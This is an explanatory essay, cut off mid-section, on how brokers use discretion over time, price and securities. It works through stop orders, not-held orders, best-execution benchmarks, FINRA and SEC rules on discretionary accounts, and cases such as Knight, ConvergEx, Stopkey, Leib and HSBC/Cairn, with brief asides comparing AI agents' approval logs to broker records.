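Even a well-defined trigger can cause trouble when many agents use similar ones. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares of XYZ at each of $90, $88, $86 and $84. Three customers have stop orders to sell 1,000 shares each, at $90, $89 and $87. Another investor sells 1,000 shares at $90. This triggers the first stop, which sells at $88. That sale triggers the second stop, which sells at $86, and that triggers the third, which sells at $84. One investor's sale has led to a $6 fall in the price, but a checker who examined each stop order separately would approve all three sales.

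If each stop order also has a limit $2 below its stop price, the first still sells at $88. The second is triggered, but it can't sell below $87 and the best bid is $86, so it remains unfilled. No trade takes place at $87 or less, so the third order isn't triggered. Each customer set a limit only for their own sale, but the limits also protected the third customer from the other two orders.

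## Not-held orders and discretion over time and price

Limit and stop orders restrict the broker with a set price, while a not-held order relies on the broker's judgment. The SEC's *Disclosure of Order Handling Information* (2018) contrasts the broker's "price and time discretion" over a not-held order with the duty to attempt to execute a held order immediately. An ordinary market order is held. A customer can still add a limit to a not-held order, as in "buy 300,000 XYZ today, not held, top price $51".

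Institutions such as pension funds use not-held orders because a large order can move the price against them. Suppose a fund wants 300,000 shares of XYZ, and sellers are offering 20,000 at $50.00, another 20,000 at $50.05, and so on in steps of five cents. A market order would buy at fifteen prices, up to $50.70. The fund would pay $50.35 on average, or $105,000 more than if it had bought every share at $50.00. For large orders, this effect on the price matters more than the dealer's spread, according to FINRA's *Department of Market Regulation vs. John Patrick Leighton and Kenneth D. Pasternak* (2010), a disciplinary decision about not-held orders.

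A broker that buys 20,000 shares and then waits gives new sellers time to arrive. It also hides the size of the order from traders who might otherwise buy first and push up the price. But the price may rise during the wait for reasons unrelated to the fund. Nobody knows in the morning whether it will be better to buy before or after lunch, so the fund leaves that choice to the broker. By default, the broker has this discretion only until the end of the day.

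### What "not held" excuses

Suppose XYZ trades at $49.50 at ten o'clock and the broker buys at $50.20 at two. If the order was held, the customer can demand to know why the broker ignored the earlier price, but on a not-held order, missing a better price is not in itself a breach. NASD guidance from 1997, which FINRA quotes, relieves the broker of its normal responsibility for time and price if it has properly exercised its judgment.

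A broker exercises no judgment when it forgets the order until five minutes before the close, and it misuses its judgment when it delays the order to profit at the customer's expense. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Pasternak*, Judge Pisano (2008) identified two duties that apply even to a not-held order. The broker must use reasonable diligence to provide best execution, and if it commits its own capital to the trade, it must give the customer a fair price.

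Best execution is the general standard for judging how brokers use the discretion an order leaves them. FINRA adopted it in Rule 5310 from an NASD rule that required brokers to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer's price would be "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". The SEC proposed its own best-execution rule in December 2022 but withdrew it in June 2025, leaving FINRA's rule as the main written standard for shares.

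The standard concerns the broker's diligence, so a poor price does not prove a breach. Pisano lists what a court must consider: the stock's price, volatility and liquidity, the size of the trade, market conditions, the customer's instructions, and the prices other dealers were offering. An expert witness in the case called the duty on small orders "plain vanilla" best execution, which means trading immediately at the best available price. A checker can test that against the quotes at the time, but for a large not-held order, the checker has to reconstruct several hours of trading and ask what a diligent broker would have done.

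### Two benchmarks for one order

Brokers and customers often make an execution easier to judge by agreeing on a benchmark, a reference price to compare it with. Two of the main benchmarks are the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) and implementation shortfall, and the same order can do well on one and badly on the other. SEC staff mention both as goals for the trading algorithms that brokers use.

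Suppose a customer decides to buy 10,000 shares of XYZ when the price is $50.00. The broker fills the order in three pieces while the price rises. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all trades in each part of the day take place at one price.

| Part of the day | Price | Shares bought for the customer | Shares traded in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | $50.20 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Midday | $50.60 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
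| Afternoon | $51.00 | 2,000 | 50,000 |

The customer pays $504,800, or $50.48 a share.

VWAP is the total value of all trades in the market divided by the number of shares traded. Here it is $5,072,000 divided by 100,000, or $50.72. The broker has beaten it by 24 cents a share, or $2,400.

Implementation shortfall compares the actual cost with what the whole order would have cost at the price when the customer decided to buy. That would have been $500,000, so the shortfall is $4,800, or just under 1%, before commission. The broker bought at a lower price than the average buyer that day, but the customer still paid for the rise in price.

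VWAP is a weak test when the customer's own order makes up much of the trading. Let *s* be the customer's share of the volume, *c* the average price the customer paid and *o* the average price in all other trades. Then VWAP is *sc* + (1 − *s*)*o*, and the customer's price differs from it by (1 − *s*)(*c* − *o*). If the customer accounts for 90% of the volume and pays $1 more than everyone else, its price is only 10 cents above VWAP. A dealer may also be able to move a benchmark with its own trades, as in the later dispute between the bank HSBC and the oil company Cairn Energy.

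VWAP can also hide a delay. Suppose the broker forgets the order until the afternoon and then buys all 10,000 shares at $51.00. If the checker measures VWAP only from the broker's first purchase, VWAP is also $51.00, and the execution looks perfect despite an implementation shortfall of $10,000.

But implementation shortfall also counts market movements for or against the broker. If bad economic news had pushed XYZ down to $49.00, the forgetful broker would have appeared to save the customer $10,000.

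It can also reward a broker for leaving an order unfinished. Suppose the broker buys 5,000 shares in the morning at $50.20 and then stops. The shortfall on those shares is only $1,000. But the other 5,000 now cost $51.00 each, $5,000 more in total than when the customer decided to buy. Including them brings the shortfall to $6,000, compared with $4,800 for completing the order.

The result also depends on who records the starting time. FINRA describes an earlier case, *Nicolas*, in which a firm delayed time-stamping a customer's market orders until it had built up a position of exactly the same size. In a rising market, a late time stamp on a purchase also raises the recorded starting price and reduces the measured shortfall.

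A user who tells an AI agent to book a flight "some time this week, when the fare looks good" gives it much the same discretion. A service outside the agent could record the fare at the time of the instruction and use it to calculate the shortfall. A counterpart to VWAP would be harder to calculate, because airlines do not publish each fare as passengers pay it.

### The Knight dispute

Knight Securities was one of the largest Nasdaq market makers during the technology boom of 1999 and 2000. Nearly all its orders from institutions were not-held orders, and its leading sales trader, Joseph Leighton, handled most of the largest accounts. Knight filled institutional orders from its own account. To fill a buy order, it bought shares in the market and resold them to the customer at a different price. It charged no commission and kept the difference, and the customer saw only the resale price.

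The SEC (2004) gave the example of an order to sell 72,700 shares of ViroPharma on 18 January 2000. Within minutes of the market's opening, Knight sold more than 100,000 shares it did not yet own, at an average of almost $80. It then bought the customer's shares in three pieces, all at $75, and made about $350,000.

The SEC found that Knight had defrauded its customers thousands of times. When the price moved in Knight's favor, Knight delayed filling the order and gave the customer a worse price than it had obtained for itself. When the price moved against Knight, it filled the order while it could still make a profit. Knight agreed to pay about $79 million, including a fine to the NASD, without admitting or denying the findings.

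Kenneth Pasternak, Knight's chief executive, and John Leighton, Joseph's brother and supervisor, fought the charges against them and won. Pisano found for them after a trial in 2008. In 2010 FINRA's appeal body reversed a disciplinary panel that had fined each of them $100,000. Both decisions rejected the claim that Joseph Leighton had committed fraud.

The parties disagreed about what price the customers were entitled to. FINRA's enforcement staff argued that Knight should have charged its own cost plus a few cents, at most 12 cents a share. Leighton said the customers wanted a price close to the market's average while their order was open, whatever Knight had paid. In another of the SEC's examples, Knight bought about 147,000 shares of Applied Micro Circuits for a customer at roughly $91 and resold them at roughly $93, a difference of nearly $300,000 on those shares alone.

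Traders from the institutions testified that they had assumed they would pay Knight's cost plus a small charge, but they had never told Leighton this. Neither they nor Leighton could remember the instructions for the disputed trades, and no written record of them existed. The institutions had watched the market during the day and compared their prices with VWAP and other benchmarks. They could refuse a price they disliked. They could also cancel the rest of an order, which would leave Knight holding shares it had bought to fill that order.

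The evidence about profits was weak too. Knight ran all its trades in a stock through one account, so investigators could not reliably match its purchases to a particular customer's order. FINRA's staff selected trades largely for their high recorded profits and reconstructed 56 out of more than 23,000. In the court case, Pisano found adequate evidence of instructions or market conditions for possibly three of the 42 trades at issue.

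The two rulings therefore do not establish that Knight's prices were good. Pisano gave weight to the customers' satisfaction at the time, but the customers could not compare their prices with Knight's costs. The settlement is not strong evidence of fraud either, because Knight admitted nothing. A pricing rule in each order would have left much less to argue about. An auditor could have checked "VWAP from 9:30 until noon, plus five cents" from market data. To check "Knight's cost plus five cents", the auditor would also have needed Knight to keep its trades for that order separate.

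Both decisions also held that Knight owed these institutions no general fiduciary duty. The institutions knew they were trading with a dealer, and they kept control of their orders by giving instructions and checking on Leighton during the day. Manning, by contrast, placed an order with Hutton and waited, and the SEC held that Hutton owed Manning a fiduciary's loyalty. A customer who supervises a broker closely may therefore have a weaker claim to that loyalty.

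### Trading ahead of a not-held order

A dealer that fills a large purchase from its own account usually has to buy shares before selling them to the customer. FINRA Rule 5320, which bans trading ahead of customers, would make this difficult if it applied. Credit Suisse's *Customer Notices FINRA Rule 5320* tells customers that not-held orders fall outside that rule. The NASD's 1997 guidance let a firm trade ahead of a not-held order if necessary to fill the order at an acceptable price. The firm could get a better price than the customer.

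FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, in force since 2013, separately limits this freedom. It bars a firm from trading on non-public knowledge of an imminent large trade, generally one of 10,000 shares or more, and also covers related instruments such as options. Splitting the order into small pieces does not avoid the rule if the whole order could have a material effect on the market. The rule has no exception for not-held orders.

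The firm may still buy shares to fill the customer's order. If its purchases could affect the market, it must minimize any harm to the customer, must not put its own interests first, and must have the customer's consent. It can get consent by sending a letter that the customer does not object to, or by explaining the terms orally for each order and documenting the customer's agreement.

A checker can confirm the consent from a document, but the other two conditions require judgment. Suppose a firm with a customer's order to buy 100,000 shares buys 50,000 for its own account. It may be building up shares to fill the order, or it may be planning to sell them after the customer's remaining purchases push up the price. Its trading records would look the same in both cases until it sold the shares.

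### Hidden charges at ConvergEx

The SEC (2013) had a clearer case against three brokerage subsidiaries of ConvergEx, a global trading services company. The brokers told customers that they charged a stated commission for each trade, but they routinely sent orders through an affiliate in Bermuda, which took no risk and added a second charge by altering the price. If the affiliate bought shares at $50.00 and passed them on at $50.03, for example, the three cents were a hidden mark-up.

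Many customers paid more than double what they thought they were paying. In a later complaint against a former chief executive of one subsidiary, the SEC alleged that a university had paid about $93,000 in disclosed commissions and about $543,000 in hidden charges. The three firms admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay more than $107 million.

The SEC's announcement describes large institutional orders but does not specify whether they were not-held orders. The case did not depend on this, because discretion over time and price does not let a broker lie about its charges. Knight's customers had agreed to prices that included the dealer's profit, but ConvergEx's customers had been promised trading for a stated commission. With the affiliate's true records, the customers could have found the hidden charge by subtraction, but they did not have them, and when some asked about the brokers' total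 pay, the brokers gave them falsified trading data.

### What brokers have to report

Under the SEC's Rule 606(b)(3), the six-month report that a customer can request on not-held orders must break the data down by month and trading venue. It must also show how the broker handled the orders internally, how often the orders supplied liquidity by waiting for someone else to trade with them, and how often they removed it by trading with an order already there. The report includes the average fees the broker paid and rebates it received, so a customer might notice that the broker sent most orders to the venue that paid it the largest rebate.

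The SEC originally proposed to give the right to this report only for orders worth at least $200,000. The final rule instead based the right on whether the order was not held, which ties the report to the broker's discretion. The SEC also dropped a plan to make brokers classify their routing strategies as passive, neutral or aggressive.

The report does not always trace an order to its execution. In one example from SEC staff, broker A uses broker B's software to send an order to broker C, and C decides where to send it next. A has to report that the order went to C, but doesn't have to report where C sent it. The report also leaves out the price a dealer paid for shares before reselling them to the customer, the figure that Knight's customers lacked.

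Held orders are easier to judge because the broker is supposed to act immediately, so the execution price can be compared with the quotes when the order arrives. Under Rule 605, exchanges, market makers and large brokers publish monthly statistics on how well they execute orders, excluding not-held orders. Amendments from 2024 added the effective spread as a percentage of the quoted spread, which the SEC describes as a measure of how much price improvement orders received. Suppose dealers are bidding $49.98 for XYZ and asking $50.02. The quoted spread is four cents and the midpoint is $50.00. A customer who buys at $50.01 pays one cent above the midpoint. Doubling that gives an effective spread of two cents, or 50% of the quoted spread.

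The quote on arrival is not much use for a stop order, which a customer may place in June and the market may not trigger until August. The SEC's *Order Granting Limited Exemptions Pursuant to Rule 605(b) of Regulation NMS* (2026) explains that the amended rule measures the time to execution from the moment a stop order becomes executable. It gives 1 August 2026 as the compliance date for the amendments.

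Firms must exclude from their published statistics any stop order that becomes executable less than five minutes before an announced trading halt and is still at least partly unfilled when the halt begins. The SEC says such orders could distort the statistics. On a morning with hundreds of halts, like 24 August 2015, this rule could exclude many of the stop orders that customers would most want to check.

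## Discretionary accounts and the choice of what to trade

A customer who places a not-held order still chooses the security and the quantity. In a discretionary account, the broker may choose those too, so the customer may not learn which company they have invested in until the confirmation arrives. FINRA Rule 3260, which governs these accounts, derives from NASD Rule 2510. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-63* (2009) compares the NASD rule with a similar New York Stock Exchange rule.

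### What the customer and the firm must sign

Before a broker uses any discretionary power, FINRA requires the customer to authorize "a stated individual or individuals" in writing, and a partner, officer or manager to accept the account in writing on the firm's behalf. If the customer authorizes only Jones, a colleague may not pick stocks for the account while Jones is on holiday.

Rule 3260 doesn't prescribe what the authorization must contain. A customer could write "US shares only, and no more than 10% in any one company", or grant full discretion. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22* (2015) proposed that brokers should use their power only in the manner and on the terms the customer had specified. Under that wording, FINRA could have treated a breach of the 10% cap as a breach of Rule 3260. FINRA left the wording out when it adopted the rule in 2019, so the cap depends mainly on the customer's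 agreement with the broker and on agency law.

After the broker enters a discretionary order, a designated supervisor must promptly approve it in writing, often too late to stop the trade. Under the 2015 draft, firms could approve trades in bulk after execution, as long as they did so promptly. Approval after execution is a check on the broker's record, and a supervisor who dislikes a purchase can only question the broker or reverse the trade at the market price.

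Rule 3260 also doesn't explicitly require the supervisor to be someone other than the broker who chose the trade. FINRA proposed making this explicit in 2009 and again in 2015. FINRA's *Rule 408T. Discretionary Power in Customers' Accounts*, which comes from the NYSE's rulebook and applies to firms that belong to both organizations, already requires frequent review by someone who is not exercising the discretion. It also requires the broker to mark each discretionary order as discretionary when entering it. A broker who could add the mark later might wait to see whether the trade made money.

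The supervisor must frequently review every discretionary account for trades that are excessive in size or number. Rule 3260 sets no figure. Forty trades in a month might suit a speculator with $5 million but ruin a pensioner with $50,000, so the reviewer has to compare the trading with the customer's resources and the character of the account. A broker who earns nothing extra from a trade has little reason to make unnecessary ones. FINRA's 2015 draft would have exempted accounts that pay only a flat fee or a percentage of their assets, because FINRA did not think excessive trading was a concern there.

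A firm may treat customers' silence as consent when it moves them in bulk from one money market fund to another, for example because the two funds are merging. These funds hold short-term, low-risk debt, and investors use them much like cash. The firm must first send customers a letter that compares the funds' fees and investment objectives and encloses the new fund's prospectus, then wait at least 30 days before making the exchange. A checker can read the letter and confirm the date. The two funds are also close substitutes, so the firm has little room to choose badly.

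FINRA last amended Rule 3260 in May 2019, and the text was unchanged in August 2026. Its recent changes have concerned related matters, including the use of silence as consent in bulk transfers of customer accounts. FINRA (2026) reported that, from 1 April 2026, firms could use letters that treat silence as consent to these transfers in appropriate circumstances, without first asking FINRA staff to state that they did not object.

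### The exception for time and price

None of these requirements applies when the broker chooses only the time and price for "a definite amount of a specified security". A customer can say by phone, "Buy 1,000 XYZ today, and use your judgment on the price." FINRA's 2009 notice confirms that customers may give this authority orally. The firm doesn't have to accept the account as discretionary or approve the order under Rule 3260.

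It is less clear whether "buy $10,000 of XYZ" specifies a definite amount, since the number of shares depends on the price the broker gets. FINRA's 2015 draft would have settled this by referring to a definite dollar amount or quantity, but the current rule uses only the word "amount". Treating a dollar figure as a definite amount seems reasonable because the customer has still fixed the size of the investment.

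The authority ends with the business day on which the customer gave it, unless the customer signs and dates a specific written instruction to the contrary. In BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Turns 300 Orally Authorized Trades Into 300 Trades Of Unauthorized Discretion* (2020), Bill Singer, a lawyer who writes about brokers' disciplinary cases, points out that this limit, read literally, could end the authority before the broker can use it. If a customer calls at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, after the market has closed, and says, "Sell my 200 shares tomorrow at whatever time and price you think best," the authority could expire that evening.

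FINRA had drafted an answer in 2009 and kept it in 2015. Authority given during a normal trading session would last until the end of that session, and authority given after the close would last through the next session. The broker could therefore sell on Wednesday. FINRA said this was consistent with industry practice, but it never added the clarification to the rule.

The one-day limit does not apply to an institution that places a good-till-cancelled order on a not-held basis. A pension fund can leave such an order open for weeks without signing anything further. FINRA refused to extend this exception to retail customers because it thought any retail order lasting beyond a session needed the full protection of written authorization and supervision.

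Even the term "institution" has had two definitions. The NASD definition that FINRA described in 2009 included any person with total assets of at least $50 million, while Rule 408T requires $45 million in net worth and $40 million in financial assets. Someone with $48 million in shares, no other assets and no debts would qualify only under Rule 408T.

The broker must record any use of time and price discretion on the order ticket. If a customer calls at ten o'clock and the broker buys at two, the delay would look like neglect to a reviewer unless the ticket showed that the broker had claimed permission to wait.

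### Where futures and advisory rules draw the line

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something, such as wheat or Swiss francs, at a set price on a later date. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the brokers who trade them for customers. Under its Rule 166.2 (eCFR, *§ 166.2 Authorization to trade*), a broker may make a trade only if the customer has specified the precise contract and exact amount, or has authorized the broker in writing to trade without such instructions. Someone the customer has chosen to control the account may also specify the trade.

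The CFTC therefore draws its line in almost the same place as FINRA, but gives the broker more freedom over timing. Futures brokers always have discretion over time and price, according to CFTC's *Futures Commission Merchants (FCMs)*, and Rule 166.2 contains no end-of-day expiry. It also doesn't require a named individual or the firm's acceptance of the account. But the rule allows general written authorization only for some kinds of contract, and customers of retail foreign exchange dealers must specify each trade. This was still the rule in June 2026.

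The SEC instead asks whether a person with discretion is still acting as a broker. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, someone who gives investment advice for pay is generally an investment adviser and owes clients a fiduciary duty. A broker is exempt if its advice is "solely incidental" to its business as a broker and it receives no special compensation for it. In an interpretation published in the Federal Register (2019), the SEC concluded that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account falls outside this exemption. Such a broker manages the customer's investments continuously, and the individual trades are only a means of doing so.

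Temporary or limited discretion can still count as brokerage. The SEC listed seven examples that would not, on their own, make someone an adviser:

- choosing the time or price for a definite amount of a specified security;
- trading occasionally while a customer is briefly unavailable;
- managing cash, for instance by exchanging one money market fund for another;
- trading to meet margin requirements, which are the broker's demands for collateral, or other obligations that the customer has specified;
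- selling a security at a loss for tax purposes and buying a similar one;
- buying a bond with a specified credit rating and maturity;
- trading a security or type of security within specific parameters set by the customer.

Only the example about time and price matches FINRA's exception. Most of the others involve some choice of security or amount, so a broker may need the customer's written authorization for them even though the SEC doesn't regard the relationship as advisory.

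The SEC's test is also harder to apply. An earlier version of the list allowed discretion during a customer's absence "not to exceed a few months". The SEC removed that phrase because even a few months might suggest an advisory relationship, but it did not set a shorter limit. A checker has to consider the totality of the facts and circumstances. For FINRA's exception, the checker can usually start by asking whether the customer stated the security and the amount.

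Several commenters on the SEC's proposals wanted any discretion over investments to bring a broker under the Advisers Act. In 2021 the *Petition for a Rulemaking to Finalize Proposed Interpretive Rule*, from the financial planners' organization XY Planning Network, asked the SEC to withdraw the interpretation. A stricter line would be easier to check, but the SEC noted that a broker who has to contact the customer before trading may get a worse price because of the delay. The SEC asked for data on the discretionary services that brokers offered and received none, so nobody could say how much money was at stake.

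### Six instructions

The following instructions show how the FINRA and SEC tests divide ordinary requests. In each case, X is the name of a company's stock.

| Instruction | Left to the broker | FINRA Rule 3260 | SEC's 2019 interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy 100 X when it looks right" | Time and price | Oral instruction is enough, but it lapses at the end of the business day | Brokerage |
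| "Buy $10,000 of X some time this week" | Time and price, which determine the number of shares | The customer must sign and date an instruction for the authority to last all week | Brokerage |
| "Buy some X" | Quantity, time and price | Written authorization and the firm's acceptance, because the amount is open | Probably brokerage if it happens once |
| "Sell whatever you must to raise $10,000" | Which securities to sell, and how many | Written authorization and the firm's acceptance, because the security is open | Brokerage if the money is for an obligation the customer has specified; otherwise it depends on the circumstances |
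| "While I'm away next week, buy $10,000 of a five-year bond rated AA" | The issuer, time and price | Written authorization and the firm's acceptance, because many bonds fit the description | Brokerage |
| "Invest my savings for growth" | Everything except the broad aim | Written authorization and the firm's acceptance | Investment advice, so the Advisers Act applies |

A customer who tells a broker to trade "when it looks right" may mean any time in the next month, but under Rule 3260 the broker's authority ends that day. If the broker doesn't mention this, the customer may believe the order is still active when no one has authority to execute it.

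"Buy some X" gives the broker more discretion than "buy 100 X", because the broker could buy ten shares or ten thousand. If X were a futures contract, "buy some X" would also fail the CFTC's test, while "buy 100 X when it looks right" would pass and would not expire at the end of the day.

The request to raise $10,000 specifies the amount but not what to sell. A broker could raise the money by selling the customer's safest bond or the shares with the largest taxable gain. A checker could confirm that the broker raised $10,000 and sold no more than necessary, but could not tell from the instruction whether the broker sold the right thing. The customer could narrow the choice by adding "sell the money market fund first, and never the XYZ shares".

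### Why oral consent was not enough

Between January 2016 and June 2018, Douglas Stopkey, a broker at Merrill Lynch, made about 300 trades in seven accounts belonging to four older customers without speaking to them on the day of the trade. According to the FINRA settlement that BrokeAndBroker quotes, the customers had told him orally that he could use discretion, and none of them complained. But they had not authorized him in writing, and Merrill Lynch had not accepted the accounts as discretionary.

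Stopkey had also misled his firm. On three annual questionnaires he denied using time or price discretion or entering orders before speaking to clients. He marked the tickets for about 65 trades "unsolicited", meaning the customer had proposed the trade, although he hadn't discussed them with the customers. When compliance staff asked about one trade, he inaccurately suggested that it had been the customer's idea.

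FINRA suspended him for 30 days but did not fine him, because he had already paid Virginia's securities regulator a $10,000 fine and $5,000 in costs for the same conduct.

According to the settlement, the customers gave oral consent, so Stopkey may well have had actual authority under agency law, which doesn't generally require a written grant. But he still broke FINRA's rule by trading without written authorization. With that authorization, Merrill Lynch would have known it had seven discretionary accounts to supervise. Without it, and with false answers on the questionnaires, the firm had little reason to approve his orders as discretionary or review the accounts for excessive trading.

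Oral consent is also poor evidence of how far the authority went. InvestmentNews' *Finra suspends ex-Morgan Stanley broker who made hundreds of CD trades* describes a broker named Strnad, whose trading in certificates of deposit, which pay interest for a fixed term, cost an elderly client almost $4,300 in unnecessary commissions. Strnad's lawyer said the conduct was closer to exceeding the discretion that the client had given orally. To test that account, a checker would have to know what the client said and how both of them understood it. If the client had signed an instruction to "replace each certificate when it matures", a checker could have compared the trades with the maturity dates.

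Memories of a conversation can also change with the result of the trade. Suppose a broker buys XYZ at $50 after a vague conversation. If the price rises to $60, the customer has no reason to dispute the purchase. If it falls to $40, the customer may sincerely remember refusing, while the broker has an incentive to remember a yes. A lack of complaint doesn't show that the customer agreed either, because the customer may not have noticed the trade.

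An AI agent that writes "user approved this purchase" in its own log creates much the same problem as Stopkey's order tickets. The checker needs the record of approval to come from the user or from a system the agent cannot edit.

### The objection from customers who wanted the trades

Gregory Barr, a broker at Deutsche Bank Securities, discussed the same stock with four customers in November 2013. Each told him orally that he could sell at his discretion if the price fell. He sold for all four on 21 November, about seven to ten days later, without speaking to them again. FINRA suspended him for ten business days and fined him $5,000, according to BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Says Customer Oral Authorization Not Worth The Paper It's Not Written* (2016). His employer had already dismissed him, though it knew of no customer complaints.

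Barr said that his customers had approved the trades and had not complained or lost money, and that he had acted in their best interest. If that is right, he was punished under the rule for doing what his customers had asked. The rule may also have discouraged other brokers from acting before they could reach a customer, even when a stock was falling and waiting could cost the customer money. Singer considers the sanctions relatively moderate but doubts that the fine was needed on top of the suspension.

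The objection has some force against the penalty, but less against the requirement. An exception for trades that the customer wanted would again require proof of what the customer wanted, and a dishonest broker would make the same claim as an honest one. Barr's customers also had easy alternatives. They could have signed and dated a note extending his authority. If they knew the price they wanted to sell at, they could have placed stop orders, which would have left him no discretion over when to act.

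The one-day limit is harder to defend as a measure of risk. A customer who calls at 3:55 p.m. gives the broker five minutes of discretion, while one who calls at 9:30 a.m. gives the broker six and a half hours. Neither period reflects how long a sensible broker might need. But the limit makes auditing easier, because an auditor can compare the dates of the conversation and the trade instead of deciding when an oral permission has become too old.

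### Excessive trading and who controlled the account

A broker can abuse written authority, so Rule 3260 also prohibits excessive trading. A 2018 FINRA hearing decision in a case involving the firm Windsor Street Capital describes how such trading can drain an account. In almost every month from September 2014 to June 2015, the customers' brokers sold the account's entire position in a single stock and soon used the proceeds to buy it back. Commissions were as high as 3.5% per trade, and each sale and repurchase generally cost the customers 5% to 7%. Monthly commissions typically ran from $5,000 to $16,000.

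If each round trip costs 6%, the stock has to fall by about 6% between the sale and the repurchase for the customer to break even. If a broker sold and repurchased the stock once a month for ten months while the price stayed the same, the charges would consume about 46% of the investment, leaving the customer with far fewer shares of the same stock.

The broker handling the account in May 2015 also began trading with borrowed money, which added fees. The broker made 18 of 26 trades without speaking to the customers or having written authority. A supervisor could have detected the pattern from the trading records alone, because repeated sales and repurchases of one stock are hard to explain as a search for better investments.

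However, trading costs do not settle every case. In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch*, Sheldon Leib opened an account in December 1971 with a $30,000 inheritance and gave his objectives as "growth" and "speculative". Over the next 16 months he bought $298,507 of securities, almost ten times what he had invested. He paid $8,318 in commissions and $1,807 in interest, so the account had to earn about 34% to cover its costs, but it lost nearly everything.

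The judge, Feikens, nevertheless ruled for the broker. A claim of churning requires the broker to have controlled the account, and Leib had kept control. He was an accountant who understood the market, and he usually spoke to his broker four or five times a day. Almost all the ideas came from the broker, but Leib made the final decision on every trade. The broker therefore had no duty to stop him or to warn him that the pattern of trading was almost too risky to be profitable.

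Feikens distinguished three situations:

| Who decides | What the broker owes |
|---|---|
| The customer, in a non-discretionary account | Duties for each trade: to study a stock before recommending it, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest, describe the facts honestly, obtain authorization and execute the order promptly. These end when the trade is complete |
| The broker, in a discretionary account | Continuing duties: to manage the account according to the customer's needs and objectives, follow the market, report each completed trade and explain the risks of the overall strategy |
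| The broker in practice, although the account is formally non-discretionary | The same continuing duties as in a discretionary account |

Courts decide whether a broker has taken control in practice by considering the customer's age, education and experience, any personal relationship with the broker, whether the broker traded without approval, and how often the two discussed the account. These factors can conflict. The widow in *Hecht v. Harris*, like Leib, spoke to her broker often and received a record of each trade, but she won because the court found that the broker had taken full control of her account.

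When a user approves every step that an AI agent proposes, the log looks the same whether the user understood the proposals or clicked "yes" out of habit. The approvals are therefore good evidence that the user agreed to each action, but much weaker evidence that the user was in control.

A much larger case tested how far a broker's duties extend when the customer keeps control. Henryk de Kwiatkowski, an aircraft dealer and experienced currency trader, bet on the US dollar through the brokerage firm Bear Stearns. By late 1994 he held 65,000 futures contracts with a face value of $6.5 billion. He gained $228 million in less than two months, then lost $112 million in one day. By March 1995 his net loss was $215 million.

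De Kwiatkowski sued, arguing that Bear should have warned him about the risks, sent him its more pessimistic forecasts, and advised him to sell sooner. On Friday 3 March, Bear's staff had suggested waiting to sell because there are usually fewer buyers and sellers on a Friday afternoon. The dollar fell over the weekend, and de Kwiatkowski's expert witness estimated that selling on Friday would have saved him $53 million.

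A jury found Bear negligent and awarded de Kwiatkowski $111.5 million, or $164.5 million with interest. The appeals court reversed the judgment in 2002. Judge Jacobs (2002) explained in *Henryk De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.* that a broker must execute each order competently and give honest, complete information when it recommends a trade. A broker ordinarily has no duty to monitor a non-discretionary account or to keep advising the customer between trades, so the advice Bear gave de Kwiatkowski did not legally entitle him to its continuing attention.

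Bear had been watching the account closely. Its senior managers took over supervising it in November 1994 and demanded $300 million in collateral, which protected the firm if he could not pay his losses. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the decision (2002), internal policies designed to protect the broker do not give the customer additional rights. If he failed to meet a demand for collateral, the agreement also let Bear sell contracts without asking him. When Bear could not reach him on the morning of 3 March, it used this power to close 18,000 contracts, and he approved the sales later that day. Even a non-discretionary account can therefore give the broker a written, conditional power to sell.

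The decision left room for exceptions, but their extent is uncertain. The law firm Paul Weiss limits them to customers so incapacitated or vulnerable that the broker effectively takes control. The firm had some reason to prefer a narrow reading, because it had represented a securities industry association that supported Bear in the appeal. A later order from the same appeals court, the Second Circuit (2009), cites the case for "special circumstances" that include a relationship closer than an ordinary business one.

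Hicks regards the division between discretionary and non-discretionary accounts as an administrative convenience. It gives courts a starting point, but they often look for facts that justify broader or narrower duties. In *Merrill Lynch v. Boeck*, a Wisconsin case he discusses, a broker gave a customer information about the soybean crop and two days later received a new estimate that completely contradicted it. The customer kept control of the account, and the court held that the broker had no duty to pass on the new estimate. The dissenting opinion would have required the broker to correct the earlier information, partly because Merrill Lynch's advertising encouraged customers to rely on its advice.

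## The HSBC and Cairn Energy dispute over unstated limits

In December 2011 the oil and gas company Cairn Energy bought about £2.25 billion from the bank HSBC, paying in dollars. Cairn chose the amount and the time, and a published benchmark set the price, so the terms left HSBC almost nothing to decide. But HSBC had to buy pounds in the market to supply Cairn, and its buying could move the benchmark. In 2017 a New York jury convicted Mark Johnson, HSBC's global head of foreign exchange trading, of fraud over the trade. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the conviction in July 2025 in *Johnson v. United States* (2025), which describes the trade in detail.

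### How a fix works

Currencies have no official closing price, so data companies publish benchmark exchange rates, each called a "fix". In 2011 WM/Reuters published one every hour by averaging the prices of actual trades from 30 seconds before the hour to 30 seconds after.

A client can agree to buy pounds from a dealer at a future fix. The dealer usually charges no fee and tries to profit by buying the pounds for less than the fix. If it buys *N* pounds at an average price *a* and sells them at the fix *f*, it makes *N*(*f* − *a*), which is a loss if *f* is lower than *a*. A listed company may like this arrangement because it can show shareholders that it paid a published market rate.

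Traders measure exchange rates in pips. Here one pip is $0.0001 per pound, so each pip on the fix cost Cairn £2.25 billion × $0.0001, or $225,000.

A dealer that has to supply billions of pounds starts buying well before the fix. The court calls this "pre-hedging", although the industry now uses the word more narrowly. Spreading out the purchases limits their effect on the price. "Ramping" means deliberately buying in a way that pushes the fix up.

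Suppose a dealer has to supply a client with £2 billion at the fix. If it buys gradually at an average of $1.5650 and the fix is $1.5655, it makes $1 million. It could instead buy £1 billion quietly at $1.5640, then buy the other £1 billion aggressively at an average of $1.5680 and drive the fix up to $1.5700. The dealer would then make $8 million, and the client would pay $9 million more.

HSBC sold pounds to Cairn as a counterparty, not under a not-held order, and Cairn owed the 3 p.m. fix price regardless of what HSBC had paid for them. Cairn still depended on HSBC's choices about when and how fast to buy, much as a customer with a not-held order depends on the broker's. In one respect Cairn was more exposed than Knight's customers, who could refuse a price they disliked.

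### What HSBC told Cairn

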